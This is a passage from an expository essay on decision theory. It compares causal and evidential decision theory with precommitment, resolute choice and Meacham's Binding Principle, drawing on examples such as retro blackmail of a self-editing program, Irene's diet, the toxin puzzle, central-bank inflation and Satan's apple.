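Soares and Fallenstein then change the timing, in a version they call retro blackmail. The researcher first obtains the program's original code. Then, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the program gets a chance to edit itself so that it will refuse to pay. The researcher knows about this chance and takes it into account when predicting what the program will do.

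The researcher can work out from the original code whether the program would accept this edit, or "patch", when offered it. If it would, the researcher doesn't release the virus, and the program loses nothing. If it would turn the patch down, the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million.

A CDT program sees the decision differently. To predict it, the researcher considers a copy that starts from the original code and gets the same offer. The program's own decision about the patch has no causal effect on what that copy does. CDT therefore considers all four combinations:

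| | The copy accepts the patch | The copy turns it down |
|---|---|---|
| The program accepts the patch | No virus: $0 | Virus, program refuses to pay: −$150 million |
| The program turns it down | No virus: $0 | Virus, program pays: −$100 million |

If the copy's choice is held fixed, the patch can't help the program and may hurt it. If the copy accepts the patch, the patch makes no difference to the program. If the copy turns it down, the virus is coming anyway, and the patch would make the program refuse a payment that saves it $50 million. But the program and its copy run the same code and face the same decision, so a perfect prediction rules out the two combinations in which they choose differently. The program therefore loses nothing if it accepts the patch and $100 million if it turns the patch down.

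How much a CDT program would pay to avoid the patch depends on the probability s it assigns to the copy turning the patch down.

Accept the patch: −$150 million × s

Turn it down: −$100 million × s

Avoiding the patch is worth $50 million × s to the program, where s is the probability it assigns to its copy turning the patch down. If it thinks the copy is equally likely to accept or turn down the patch, it would pay up to $25 million to avoid it. Soares and Fallenstein's figure of $49 million assumes the program is certain that its copy will turn the patch down (s = 1). It would then rather pay $49 million to avoid the patch and $100 million to the researcher, $149 million in total, than accept the patch and expect to lose $150 million.

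They say that s can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal diagram. The program knows that the copy runs the same code, and it may know that this code rejects the patch. Under CDT, the program can use this knowledge to predict what the copy will do, but it must hold that prediction fixed when it imagines accepting the patch. An EDT program that hadn't yet seen whether the virus was out would treat its own acceptance as evidence that its copy accepts too, so it would accept.

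The calculation also assumes the program knows it isn't the researcher's copy. Suppose instead that it assigns equal probability to being the copy or the original, and expects the other to reject the patch. If it is the copy, accepting the patch saves the original program $100 million. If it is the original, accepting costs $50 million. Accepting gains $25 million on average, so CDT recommends it. As in the counterfactual mugging, CDT gives this answer only if the researcher predicts by running a copy that can't tell whether it is the copy and that values the original's money.

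Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT program that knows it is the original would refuse a patch against future retro blackmail, even if the offer came before the researcher had obtained the original code. A retro blackmailer bases the prediction on the code the program started with, and editing the running program doesn't change that code. In ordinary counterfactual blackmail, the researcher instead reads the program's current code, so an early edit works.

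The programmers can still prevent retro blackmail before they first run the program. Their choice of original code affects what the researcher will predict, so even under CDT they should write a program that will refuse.

### Is CDT with precommitment enough?

Defenders of CDT can accept all this and still reply that nobody needs a new theory, because an agent should follow CDT and bind itself whenever doing so has good effects. Yudkowsky and Soares make a comparison that supports part of this defence, although they use it to argue for their own theory. It involves the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. In that world, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

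An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking can't give it the lesion. Suppose someone offers the CDT agent two binding contracts, one to take only one box in Newcomb's problem and one never to smoke. It signs the Newcomb contract if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. It turns down the smoking contract, because signing would cost it $1,000 and leave its risk of cancer unchanged. If it can bind itself before the prediction, the CDT agent therefore gets the better result in both problems, unlike the EDT agent.

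Anyone who offers this defence also has to explain why CDT's advice changes once the predictor has its information. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. Burgess compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which someone can win a prize merely by intending to drink an unpleasant toxin later.

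On this view, you should commit to taking one box before the predictor gathers the information for the forecast. After that, if you are still free to choose, you should take both. This change is rational because what you can affect has changed. The same reasoning supports editing the code at t = 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and leaving it alone at t = 3.

The view also clearly implies that in retro blackmail the program should turn down the patch and pay when the demand comes, because the researcher's information comes from the original code, which the program never had a chance to influence. This is consistent, but it refutes the claim that CDT with precommitment always does as well as its rivals. The program can edit itself in any way it likes before the researcher decides, yet it loses $100 million that a program willing to accept the patch would keep.

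A defender can reply that this isn't the program's fault. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, considers someone who can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, and says that of course they should pay. This person already faces blackmail and can no longer choose to avoid it, even though people who refuse to pay may rarely face it. That reply is strong once the virus is out, but less convincing when the program turns down the patch, because the researcher hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. The defender has to say that blackmail is already unavoidable because of how an earlier version of the program would behave, even though the program is now making the decision that the researcher is trying to predict. CDT's critics dispute whether the program should treat that prediction as fixed.

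Schwarz also suggests changing what an agent cares about instead of how it makes decisions. If a blackmail victim is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, then under CDT they should refuse. In the virus case, the program would have to mind giving in more than losing $50 million. Such pride would stop the retro blackmailer if the programmers had written it into the original code. But if the program could only acquire it later, doing so would have the same effects as accepting the patch, and under CDT the program should decline for the same reason.

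It is harder to judge how much retro blackmail matters in practice. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with a program's original code could create such problems. But to predict a program that had learned from years of experience, the blackmailer would probably also need to know a good deal about that experience.

### Rules an agent would keep

A CDT agent that could edit its own decision rule would sometimes do so, which raises the question of which rules an agent would keep. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. CDT does not tile in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor would rather follow another rule.

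They prove that one form of updateless decision theory passes. An agent that follows it compares whole policies, using the probabilities it had before making any observations. The proof relies on a fairness assumption, under which the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For example, an agent that edits itself and then refuses to pay does as well as one that refuses without an edit, provided they behave the same outwardly.

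For any policy π that includes edits, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without them. Under the fairness assumption:

EU(π) = EU(eff(π))

For every policy with edits there is an equally good one without them, so the agent never has a reason to prefer editing itself. This requires the fairness assumption, because the world could otherwise reward agents just for changing their code. In retro blackmail, the agent can refuse without editing itself, provided that it also treats its copy's choice as tied to its own.

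Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because the agent settles every future choice in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision it can't yet predict. They also prove a version for an agent that makes its choices one at a time, but it needs stronger assumptions. Each edit can change only one response, and the agent must be able to judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. They describe all these results as preliminary sketches.

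A proof that an agent would keep its decision rule wouldn't show that the rule is good. If Arbital's description is right, Son of CDT passes its rule on to its successors unchanged, including the part that makes them pay a retro blackmailer.

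## Keeping to a plan by resolve alone

A contract changes the consequences of a later choice, and an edit to a program's code changes the program that will make the choice. An agent that relies on resolve changes neither. It carries out its earlier plan even though nothing outside it enforces the plan. Meacham argued that being able to do this is useless to an agent that obeys CDT or EDT at every choice. Several philosophers answer that a rational agent need not always pick the act with the best consequences from that moment on.

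### Three ways to handle a diet

Adrian Piper gives a numerical example in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, while explaining the work of the philosopher Edward McClennen. Irene wants to diet but knows she will want to give up when the time comes. She can have her dentist wire her jaw shut now, or leave it free and decide later whether to stick to the diet. She values the three possible outcomes differently now than she will later.

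| Outcome | Value to Irene now | Value to Irene later |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw free, sticks to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| Jaw wired shut | 4 | 1 |
| Jaw free, abandons the diet | 1 | 5 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes she will follow it. If Irene is naive, she leaves her jaw free because she expects to get the 5 in the top row. Later she values keeping to the diet at 3 and abandoning it at 5, so she abandons it, an outcome she earlier valued at only 1.

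A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and ignores any plan she won't follow, a strategy Strotz called consistent planning. If Irene is sophisticated, she sees that leaving her jaw free leads to an outcome worth 1, so she has it wired and gets an outcome worth 4. A classical agent that understands how it makes decisions is a sophisticated chooser, which is why the hitchhiker wants a notary.

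A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out, even if by then she would prefer something else. If Irene is resolute, she leaves her jaw unwired and sticks to the diet. This is worth 5 to her now and 3 later, whereas having the dentist wire her jaw is worth 4 and 1.

McClennen's case for resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) relies on this last comparison. Commitment devices use up money, comfort or freedom, which Irene values at both times. If she can keep to the plan without the device, she is better off by both her earlier and her later standards, so the earlier Irene isn't imposing the plan on the later one at her expense. The argument wouldn't cover a plan that the later Irene liked less than the device.

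But the later Irene has a third option, abandoning the diet for 5. By then she has escaped the dentist, so she no longer faces the wire. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at avoiding it could keep her to the plan. If those feelings make dieting worth more than 5 to her, she is just doing what she now prefers. Otherwise, she still needs a reason to choose 3 over 5.

### Comparing the plan with no plan

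The philosopher David Gauthier offers such a reason in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which adapts David Hume's story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so once he has received help, he would gain nothing by returning it. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

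The first farmer could get help by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he would return it. He can't sincerely give that assurance if he believes he will have sufficient reason to refuse when the time comes. So if he always chooses the act with the best consequences, he loses the chance to get help. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the actions it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating selects it, even when another act would serve the agent better at that moment.

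An objector can agree that the farmer should become someone who returns help and still call returning it irrational. On this view, it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier accepts that this position is consistent but sees no reason to adopt an account of rationality that defeats the agent's aims when another account doesn't.

He doesn't say that people should keep every commitment. When the time comes to act, the agent compares two expectations:

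K = how well her life will go if she takes the best act compatible with her commitment

N = how well her life would have gone if she had made no commitment at all

If K is at least N, she should keep the commitment. If K is smaller, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and she should do whatever is best now. N is only a benchmark, because she can't go back and choose it. The test doesn't compare keeping the commitment with breaking it.

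Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that is worth more than that to him but that the owner would have sold for $50. The buyer should still pay in full after receiving it, because he is better off than if he had made no offer. A buyer who felt free to back out of any offer he later found too generous would have trouble finding sellers. By contrast, someone who rashly promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, would have done better to promise nothing. He may break the promise if missing the meeting would barely inconvenience the friend.

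Johanna Thoma argues in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) that this reasoning fails in cases like Irene's. In Thoma's example, someone plans to watch one television episode during a coffee break and then return to work. Before the break, she ranks one episode above none and none above two. After the first episode, she ranks two above one and one above none. Later she returns to her original ranking. By Gauthier's test, she should stop after one episode, because without a resolution she would have foreseen the temptation and watched none, which she ranks below one even when tempted.

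To justify the test, though, Gauthier has to show that deliberating this way serves the agent's own preferences best. Thoma points out that these preferences change when the agent is tempted, and the way of deliberating that best serves her new preferences would let her watch two episodes. Thoma's objection doesn't apply to the farmer, who ranks the outcomes in the same way throughout, or to the hitchhiker and the agent who meets Omega, who learn something new but still want the same things.

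### A million dollars for an intention

Burgess compared Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will correctly detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you will then be free to change your mind.

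If you still plan at midnight to take the money and leave the toxin alone, you don't intend to drink it. The same is true if you plan to form the intention and drop it afterwards. The billionaire's contract rules out incentives to drink, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't, or signing over everything you own to your least favourite political party in that event. It also rules out hypnosis and ways of forgetting the facts.

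Kavka thinks this is difficult because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. If it were a command to yourself, you could give the command at midnight and collect the million dollars. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. You can't intend something merely because you would be rewarded for intending it, just as you can't form a belief merely to get a reward.

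Many philosophers conclude that a rational person who understands the offer can't win the money. She knows that tomorrow, drinking will gain her nothing and make her ill for a day. She expects to be rational tomorrow, so she expects not to drink, and she can't intend to do something she is confident she won't do.

Gauthier rejects the assumption that drinking tomorrow would be irrational. A person who keeps her intention gets a million dollars and a day's illness, and without the intention she would have had neither. If she prefers the first outcome, drinking passes his test. She can know this at midnight, so she can form the intention. She then drinks, even though she already has the money.

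To defend drinking the toxin, Gauthier imagines that you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, you would do it for a million dollars. He argues that it would be better to make up your mind to drink and avoid the uncomfortable night. This shows that the ability to form the intention would be valuable, but unlike someone strapped to a couch, someone who has only made up her mind still has a choice in the morning. Gauthier knows that his critics will still call drinking irrational, and he answers that on their view a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get what she wants.

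Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his theory of planning, agrees with Gauthier that plans matter in their own right but disagrees with him about the toxin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that there is rational pressure to keep to a plan so long as nothing is wrong with it. He also thinks the planner should give weight to how she will view her choice once the plan is over. The television watcher will regret it that evening if she gives in, but someone who has banked the million and poured the toxin away will have nothing to regret the next day. Concern about future regret therefore supports stopping after one episode, but not drinking the toxin.

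This lets Bratman defend resolve against temptation without also defending drinking a toxin for no further benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement that drinking is rational, and philosophers who find the idea absurd count it against Gauthier and McClennen. But Bratman's condition doesn't help much when an agent needs someone else to expect her to keep to her plan, since the farmer who leaves for Florida without returning the help won't regret that either.

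### Refusing to reconsider

A person might also keep to her plan by not comparing the options again. The philosopher Richard Holton builds his account of resolutions on this idea. He thinks that temptation often works by corrupting a person's judgement (Liberman 2016, *Reconsidering Resolutions*). A smoker who gives in has usually changed her mind about whether she should smoke. Holton therefore describes a resolution to quit as a pair of intentions, one to stop smoking and one not to let that intention be deflected. If the smoker doesn't reopen the question, her judgement has no opportunity to shift. She has good reason not to reopen it if she expects her judgement to be worse under temptation than it was before.

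Liberman objects that temptation affects both intentions. A craving gives the smoker an apparent reason to smoke. While she intends not to, she can't rationally smoke unless she first reconsiders that intention. A reason to pursue an end is normally also a reason to take the only sensible means to it, so she has an equally strong apparent reason to reconsider. Liberman proposes that a desire could replace Holton's second intention, because a desire can block some temptations that an intention can't.

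Verbeek also bases the case for keeping to a plan on distrust of one's later judgement. His modern Ulysses decides on the way home to walk past a bar without stopping, because he doubts he will weigh beer against dinner properly once his friends call out to him. Verbeek contrasts him with an 11-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive and has noticed that older boys don't. The boy expects his preferences to change, but he has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse, so he shouldn't resolve now to avoid girls for life.

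At the cash machine in the city, the hitchhiker has no such reason to distrust her judgement. No craving clouds it, and her new belief that the driver has already rescued her is true. While still in the desert, she could already follow the whole argument for refusing to pay. But her arrival is no surprise, since she planned to pay when she got there. If she reconsiders a plan only when something unexpected happens, she will pay without working out the costs again. That explains how resolve could work, but it doesn't show that it is rational to ignore a calculation she knows to be correct.

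In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou describes a dilemma much like Meacham's, in which commitment can seem "either redundant or irrational". If Irene sticks to her diet, either her resolve has given her new preferences or she is acting against the ones she has.

Elster would say that only the first of these can happen. Verbeek reports that for Elster, an agent prefers whatever she chooses when offered both options, so nobody can choose against her preferences. On that definition, a hitchhiker who pays shows that she preferred paying, so the example describes her preferences incorrectly. Andreou instead treats preferences as a person's comparative evaluations of the options, and people don't always choose in line with these. They may act from habit or carry out an earlier plan without deliberating.

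This makes resolute action possible but not necessarily rational. To assess whether it is rational, Andreou examines arguments for not reconsidering and arguments, like Gauthier's, for judging ways of deliberating. She suggests that if these arguments succeed, a rational agent could simply resolve to do something and then do it, so paying to remove or penalise options may be needlessly roundabout, and only people who lacked resolve would need commitment devices.

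### Applying the test to the driver and to Omega

In each of the following cases, the agent has made a plan in advance. This includes the counterfactual mugging, although the agent in Nesov's version had no chance to make one.

| Choice | K: keep to the plan | N: no plan ever made | Gauthier's test | Would she later regret dropping the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink the toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $0 and no illness | Drink | No |
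| Pay the driver in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay | No |
| Pay Omega after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse | No |

The hitchhiker is in the same position as Gauthier's farmer. Without a sincere promise she would probably have died in the desert, so even after paying she is far better off than if she had promised nothing. If she accepts Gauthier's account, she can foresee that paying will be rational, so she can promise honestly without a notary. Bratman's question about regret gives her no reason to pay, because if she kept the money she would be alive and $1,000 richer.

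An agent who has agreed to Omega's terms before the toss fares worse under the test. If the coin lands tails, she knows that the agreement has brought her nothing and that keeping it will cost her $100, so paying would leave her worse off than if she had never agreed. She can foresee this before the toss, so she can't sincerely plan to pay. Omega foresees her refusal, and she loses an arrangement worth $4,950 on average.

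Gauthier works through a similar case with the two farmers. If nobody helps the first farmer, he gets 5. If his neighbour helps him and he returns the help, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, depending on luck. Before he knows his luck, exchanging help is worth more to him than harvesting alone:

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

If his luck is bad, however, returning the help leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so he shouldn't do it. He can sincerely offer only to return the help if his luck is good. The neighbour gets 9 without helping, 10 if he helps and receives help in return, and 0 if he helps and receives none. He values the conditional offer at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is less than 9, so he turns it down, and the first farmer ends up with 5.

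Gauthier had earlier held that an agent should carry out a commitment if making it was reasonable given what she knew then and events have turned out in a way she allowed for. On that view, the unlucky farmer should return the help, and an agent who agreed to Omega's terms should pay if the coin lands tails.

Gauthier gave up this view largely because of threats. Someone can reasonably make a threat that will probably work, even though carrying it out would be terrible. If the threat fails, she knows that making it has left her worse off and that carrying it out would make things even worse. Parfit (2001) illustrates the earlier view with a man who becomes disposed to ignore threats because he can expect this to protect him from a habitual blackmailer. In a momentary lapse, the blackmailer threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. On the earlier view, he should ignore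 the threat, although he knows that both of them will die. Gauthier once accepted this, but later required that the disposition actually have made the agent's life go better.

The revised test allows some risk if the agent adopts a policy that covers many cases. Gauthier gives the example of a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may cost more than it brings in, but the firm should still retaliate if the policy leaves it better off overall, counting both past gains and those it still expects. Similarly, an agent with a long-standing policy of accepting and honouring favourable gambles could pay Omega if the policy as a whole has benefited her by more than $100. But her reason to pay would then depend on luck, since someone with the same policy whose other gambles had not gone well enough would have no reason to pay.

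Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that theories like Gauthier's have trouble justifying any plan that involves risk. She explores one possible remedy, which is to count a chance of benefit as a benefit in itself. In Omega's deal, an agent who planned to pay would then have received something valuable before the toss, a 50% chance of $10,000. Even after paying $100, she could be better off than if she had made no plan. A critic will reply that the chance is gone after tails, just as a losing lottery ticket is worth nothing however good the odds were.

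All of this assumes that the agent made a plan. Nesov's agent never did, so even Gauthier's original view gives her no past commitment to act on. McClennen mentions that an agent who never resolved anything might still treat as relevant what she would have resolved if she had considered the matter earlier, a possibility Piper takes up in her chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*. This requires more than the ability to carry out a plan, because the agent would be acting on a plan that nobody made.

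### Inflation and the timeless perspective

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same problem in public policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they showed that a government that makes the best choice at each date can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule, even if its goals never change. For example, a government may not want people to build houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, its best response is to pay for flood defences, and people build because they foresee this.

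Their main example is inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what the public expected, and falls by one percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. The central bank wants no inflation and 3% unemployment, and measures its loss in a year as follows:

loss = inflation² + (unemployment − 3)²

| Inflation the public expects | Inflation the bank chooses | Unemployment | Loss |
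|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 4 |
| 0% | 1% | 4% | 2 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 8 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 16 |

If the public expects no inflation, the bank does best to create 1%. The public can work this out, so it won't expect zero. The bank's best response matches the public's expectation only at 2%, where unemployment is no lower than it would have been without inflation and the loss is 8. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be 4. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended rules, and institutions that make them slow and difficult to change, which would serve as a commitment device.

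A resolute bank might keep inflation at zero without a commitment device. Once the public expects zero inflation, keeping to the plan brings a loss of 4, compared with 8 if the bank had never adopted it. By Gauthier's test, the bank should therefore keep to the plan, although 1% inflation would reduce this year's loss to 2.

A bank that has made no such plan also has to decide how to begin. If it works out the best plan from today onwards, it takes this year's expectations as given. When the public expects zero inflation, the best plan appears to be 1% this year and zero in every later year. But if the bank repeats the calculation next year, another exception will appear best, and a public that understands this won't expect zero.

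In 1999 the economist Michael Woodford proposed that a central bank should instead choose policy from a "timeless perspective". The bank follows the rule it would have wanted to bind itself to long ago, before anyone had formed today's expectations, and applies that rule to the shocks that have occurred since. In this example, it keeps inflation at zero from the first year, as if it had committed to do so.

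Starting this way can increase the bank's loss at first. If the public expects 2% inflation in the first year, choosing zero inflation raises unemployment to 7% and brings a loss of 16 instead of 8. If people then come to expect zero, the bank's loss in each later year is 4 instead of 8, so it makes up the difference after two more years. The bank can hope for this because the public sees its choices and may change its expectations. An agent who pays Omega after tails has no later years in which to recover her $100.

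## Is a bad result without a device a fault in the theory?

A defender of CDT can agree that a hitchhiker with a notary does far better than one without, and still deny that the theory is at fault. The defender can say that the second hitchhiker suffers because she lacks a commitment device, which a theory of choice isn't meant to supply. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend CDT this way in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, where the main example has no predictor. They hold that agents can be exploited in some situations because they can't bind themselves, even though they are rational.

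### Satan's apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: half the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. He offers Eve the pieces one at a time, waiting half as long before each new offer, so he finishes within two minutes. In Meacham's version, the value of each piece to Eve equals its fraction of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10.

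Suppose Eve's choice about one piece doesn't influence her other choices and gives her no evidence about them. If she is going to accept only finitely many of the other pieces, she stays in Eden whether or not she accepts the first. If she is going to accept infinitely many of them, she has to leave either way. Accepting the first piece adds 1/2 in both cases, so CDT and EDT both recommend it. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, which adds 1/4, and to every piece after it.

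Accept the first n pieces and no more: 1 − (1/2)^n

Accept every piece: 1 − 10 = −9

Eve would have 0.999 if she stopped after ten pieces, and 0 if she refused them all. But there is no piece at which she ought to stop, because accepting any single piece doesn't trigger the penalty. If she is accepting infinitely many pieces, refusing one still leaves infinitely many. She can work all this out before the first offer, but knowing it doesn't help, because even if she plans to stop after a million pieces, she will still gain by accepting the next one.

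Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this result easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each decides about one piece and wants only what is best for Eve. Adviser 37 is certain that he can't influence the others, so he should take piece 37. Every adviser reasons correctly, but together their choices get Eve expelled from Eden. An adviser who followed EDT and thought the others were like him might refuse, because his refusal would be evidence that they refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reasoning because they favour CDT.

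Binding acts solve Eve's problem. At the first offer, she could bind herself to accept the first million pieces and refuse the rest, which is worth almost exactly 1. No binding act is best, since binding herself to accept one more piece is always slightly better, but any large number is good enough. The binding must, however, be completely reliable. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece despite the binding, independently of the others, she would accept infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

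Another of their examples requires only two choices. Gretel is betting on where a dart has landed. She gives a probability of 1/3 to its being in a certain region of the board, but knows she is about to receive a hint that will raise this to 2/3, whatever the hint is. This can happen only if there are infinitely many possible hints. Before the hint, she accepts a bet that costs her $3 if the dart is in the region and pays $2 if it isn't. After the hint, she accepts a bet that pays $2 if the dart is in the region and costs $3 if it isn't. Each bet has an expected value of about 33 cents when she accepts it, but together they lose her $1 wherever the dart is. If she could bind herself at the start, she would commit to declining the second bet.

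### The Binding Principle

Meacham states the general claim behind this defence as the Binding Principle, which is that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He reports that Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed that they hold this view.

The principle needs one restriction. Under one possible rule, agents who can bind themselves should maximise expected utility and all other agents should minimise it. This rule would give bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse those results. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, her utilities and the available acts. CDT and EDT both meet this condition.

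If the principle is correct, Satan's apple doesn't count against either theory. But Meacham shows that accepting it would also change several other debates about CDT and EDT, not always in CDT's favor.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Followers of CDT and EDT agree that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up far richer than people who take both. Critics of CDT therefore ask its followers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. The standard reply, from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is that if a predictor richly rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will be rich, and their money doesn't show that they chose well.

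Meacham finds this unsatisfying. It shows that a follower of CDT can consistently hold that one-boxing is irrational, but a follower of EDT will deny that it is. The follower of CDT also can't easily construct the reverse case, in which a predictor rewards a choice that EDT calls irrational. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, considers a predictor who rewards people in advance for such a choice and convinces them that he has done so. Lewis concludes that the story contradicts itself, because once people believe that the predictor rewards a choice, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it.

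A better defence of CDT is to find problems in which followers of EDT also end up poor. Gibbard and Harper use Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where followers of both theories take both boxes and usually get $1,000. Someone who would take one box whatever she saw would usually get $1,000,000.

Arntzenius later found a case in which EDT does worse than CDT. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

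Bet on the Yankees every time: 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7

Bet on the Red Sox every time: 1 × $2 − 9 × $1 = −$7

A follower of CDT ignores the predictor's announcement, because it has no effect on the game, and bets on the Yankees. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because that bet pays $2 if she wins and loses only $1 if she loses. After ten games she can expect to be $7 down, whereas she could have expected to be $7 up by betting on the Yankees.

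Without the Binding Principle, these cases show that followers of either theory can end up poorer than they needed to be, so the "why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't favour EDT over CDT. If we accept the principle, the argument does favour EDT. A follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit, before seeing the contents, to taking one box and, before hearing the predictor, to betting on the Yankees. She loses only because she can't bind herself, so under the principle her losses don't count against EDT.

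The lack of a commitment device doesn't excuse all of CDT's losses. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the forecast before the agent was born, CDT never gives her a reason to bind herself to taking one box, just as it doesn't when the predictor relies on her genes. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000 even if she is able to bind herself. Arntzenius and colleagues meant to defend CDT, but their principle excuses the losses of its rival while leaving some of CDT's own unexcused.

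### Theories that recommend themselves

Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so we can ask which theory each one would recommend. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a theory self-recommending if it would recommend adopting itself. Meacham makes this precise in terms of strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem. A theory recommends itself if, of all the strategies an agent might follow, the ones its followers actually carry out are among those it ranks highest.

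No rule will pass this test in every situation, and some failures don't show that a theory is unsound. For example, an agent who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget it before she can bet, would do better by committing now to bet on heads than by deciding later with less information. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update correctly, keep the same values and follow their rule without lapses.

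Even with these limits, both theories fail. EDT ranks taking only one transparent box, whatever one sees, above what its followers do. CDT ranks accepting the first 100 pieces of apple and then stopping above what its followers do in Eden. If the agents in these two problems could bind themselves, each would choose a strategy her theory ranks highest, so under the Binding Principle neither failure counts against the theory.

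Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, don't think a theory can be the correct account of rational choice if it implies that people should stop using it as soon as possible, though they allow that such a theory deserves credit for revealing its own flaws. Some causal decision theorists, such as Burgess, accept this implication without seeing it as a flaw, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that James Joyce does too.

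### Dithering on the way to Damascus

Another complaint about CDT is that it can make a choice look worse as soon as one makes it. In an example from Gibbard and Harper, a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death predicted weeks ago which city he would choose and will be waiting there. The prediction is very reliable, so when the man leans towards Aleppo, he becomes confident that Death will be there, and CDT favours Damascus. When he leans towards Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper think this instability comes from the man's situation, not from a defect in CDT.

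The philosopher Reed Richter made the problem worse by dividing the journey into steps. The man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, and has five hours until nightfall. If he is still outside when night comes, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is tired and thirsty, so he wants to arrive soon. After a few steps towards Aleppo, he thinks Death is more likely to be there, so he turns back, and then the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. If he follows CDT, he wanders for four hours and then hurries to whichever city is nearer, and he can predict this before he sets out.

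A man who could bind himself would pick a city and walk straight there. He might regret the choice immediately, but he wouldn't have to choose again. Under the Binding Principle, then, the four wasted hours don't count against CDT either.

### Tossing a coin to escape Death

Meacham rejects the principle because he thinks it repeats a mistake from an earlier defence of CDT. That defence used "mixed acts", in which an agent lets a chance device choose for her. If the man chooses between Damascus and Aleppo by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, he has a 50% chance of surviving, and the instability tends to disappear. Some defenders of CDT therefore argued that instability didn't count against the theory, because it arose only for agents who couldn't use mixed acts.

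Meacham objects that the man with the coin faces a different problem. He has options that the original man lacked, and his chance of survival is one half rather than almost nothing. We therefore can't use CDT's advice to him to judge its advice to the original man. Being able to randomise is useful, but so is knowing everything, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice just because an all-knowing agent wouldn't need it.

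The same objection applies to binding. Arntzenius and colleagues can correctly say that Eve would have been all right if she could have bound herself, but Meacham replies that this only means she would have been all right in a different situation.

Meacham thinks the Binding Principle may seem plausible because people confuse it with a weaker claim, that it's unfair to criticize a rule for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding. He accepts the weaker claim, but it doesn't help CDT or EDT, because other rules do avoid these results. His own rule, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do, allows Eve to stop. The theories of Gauthier and McClennen require her to stop if she has planned to.

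### How a defender can answer Meacham

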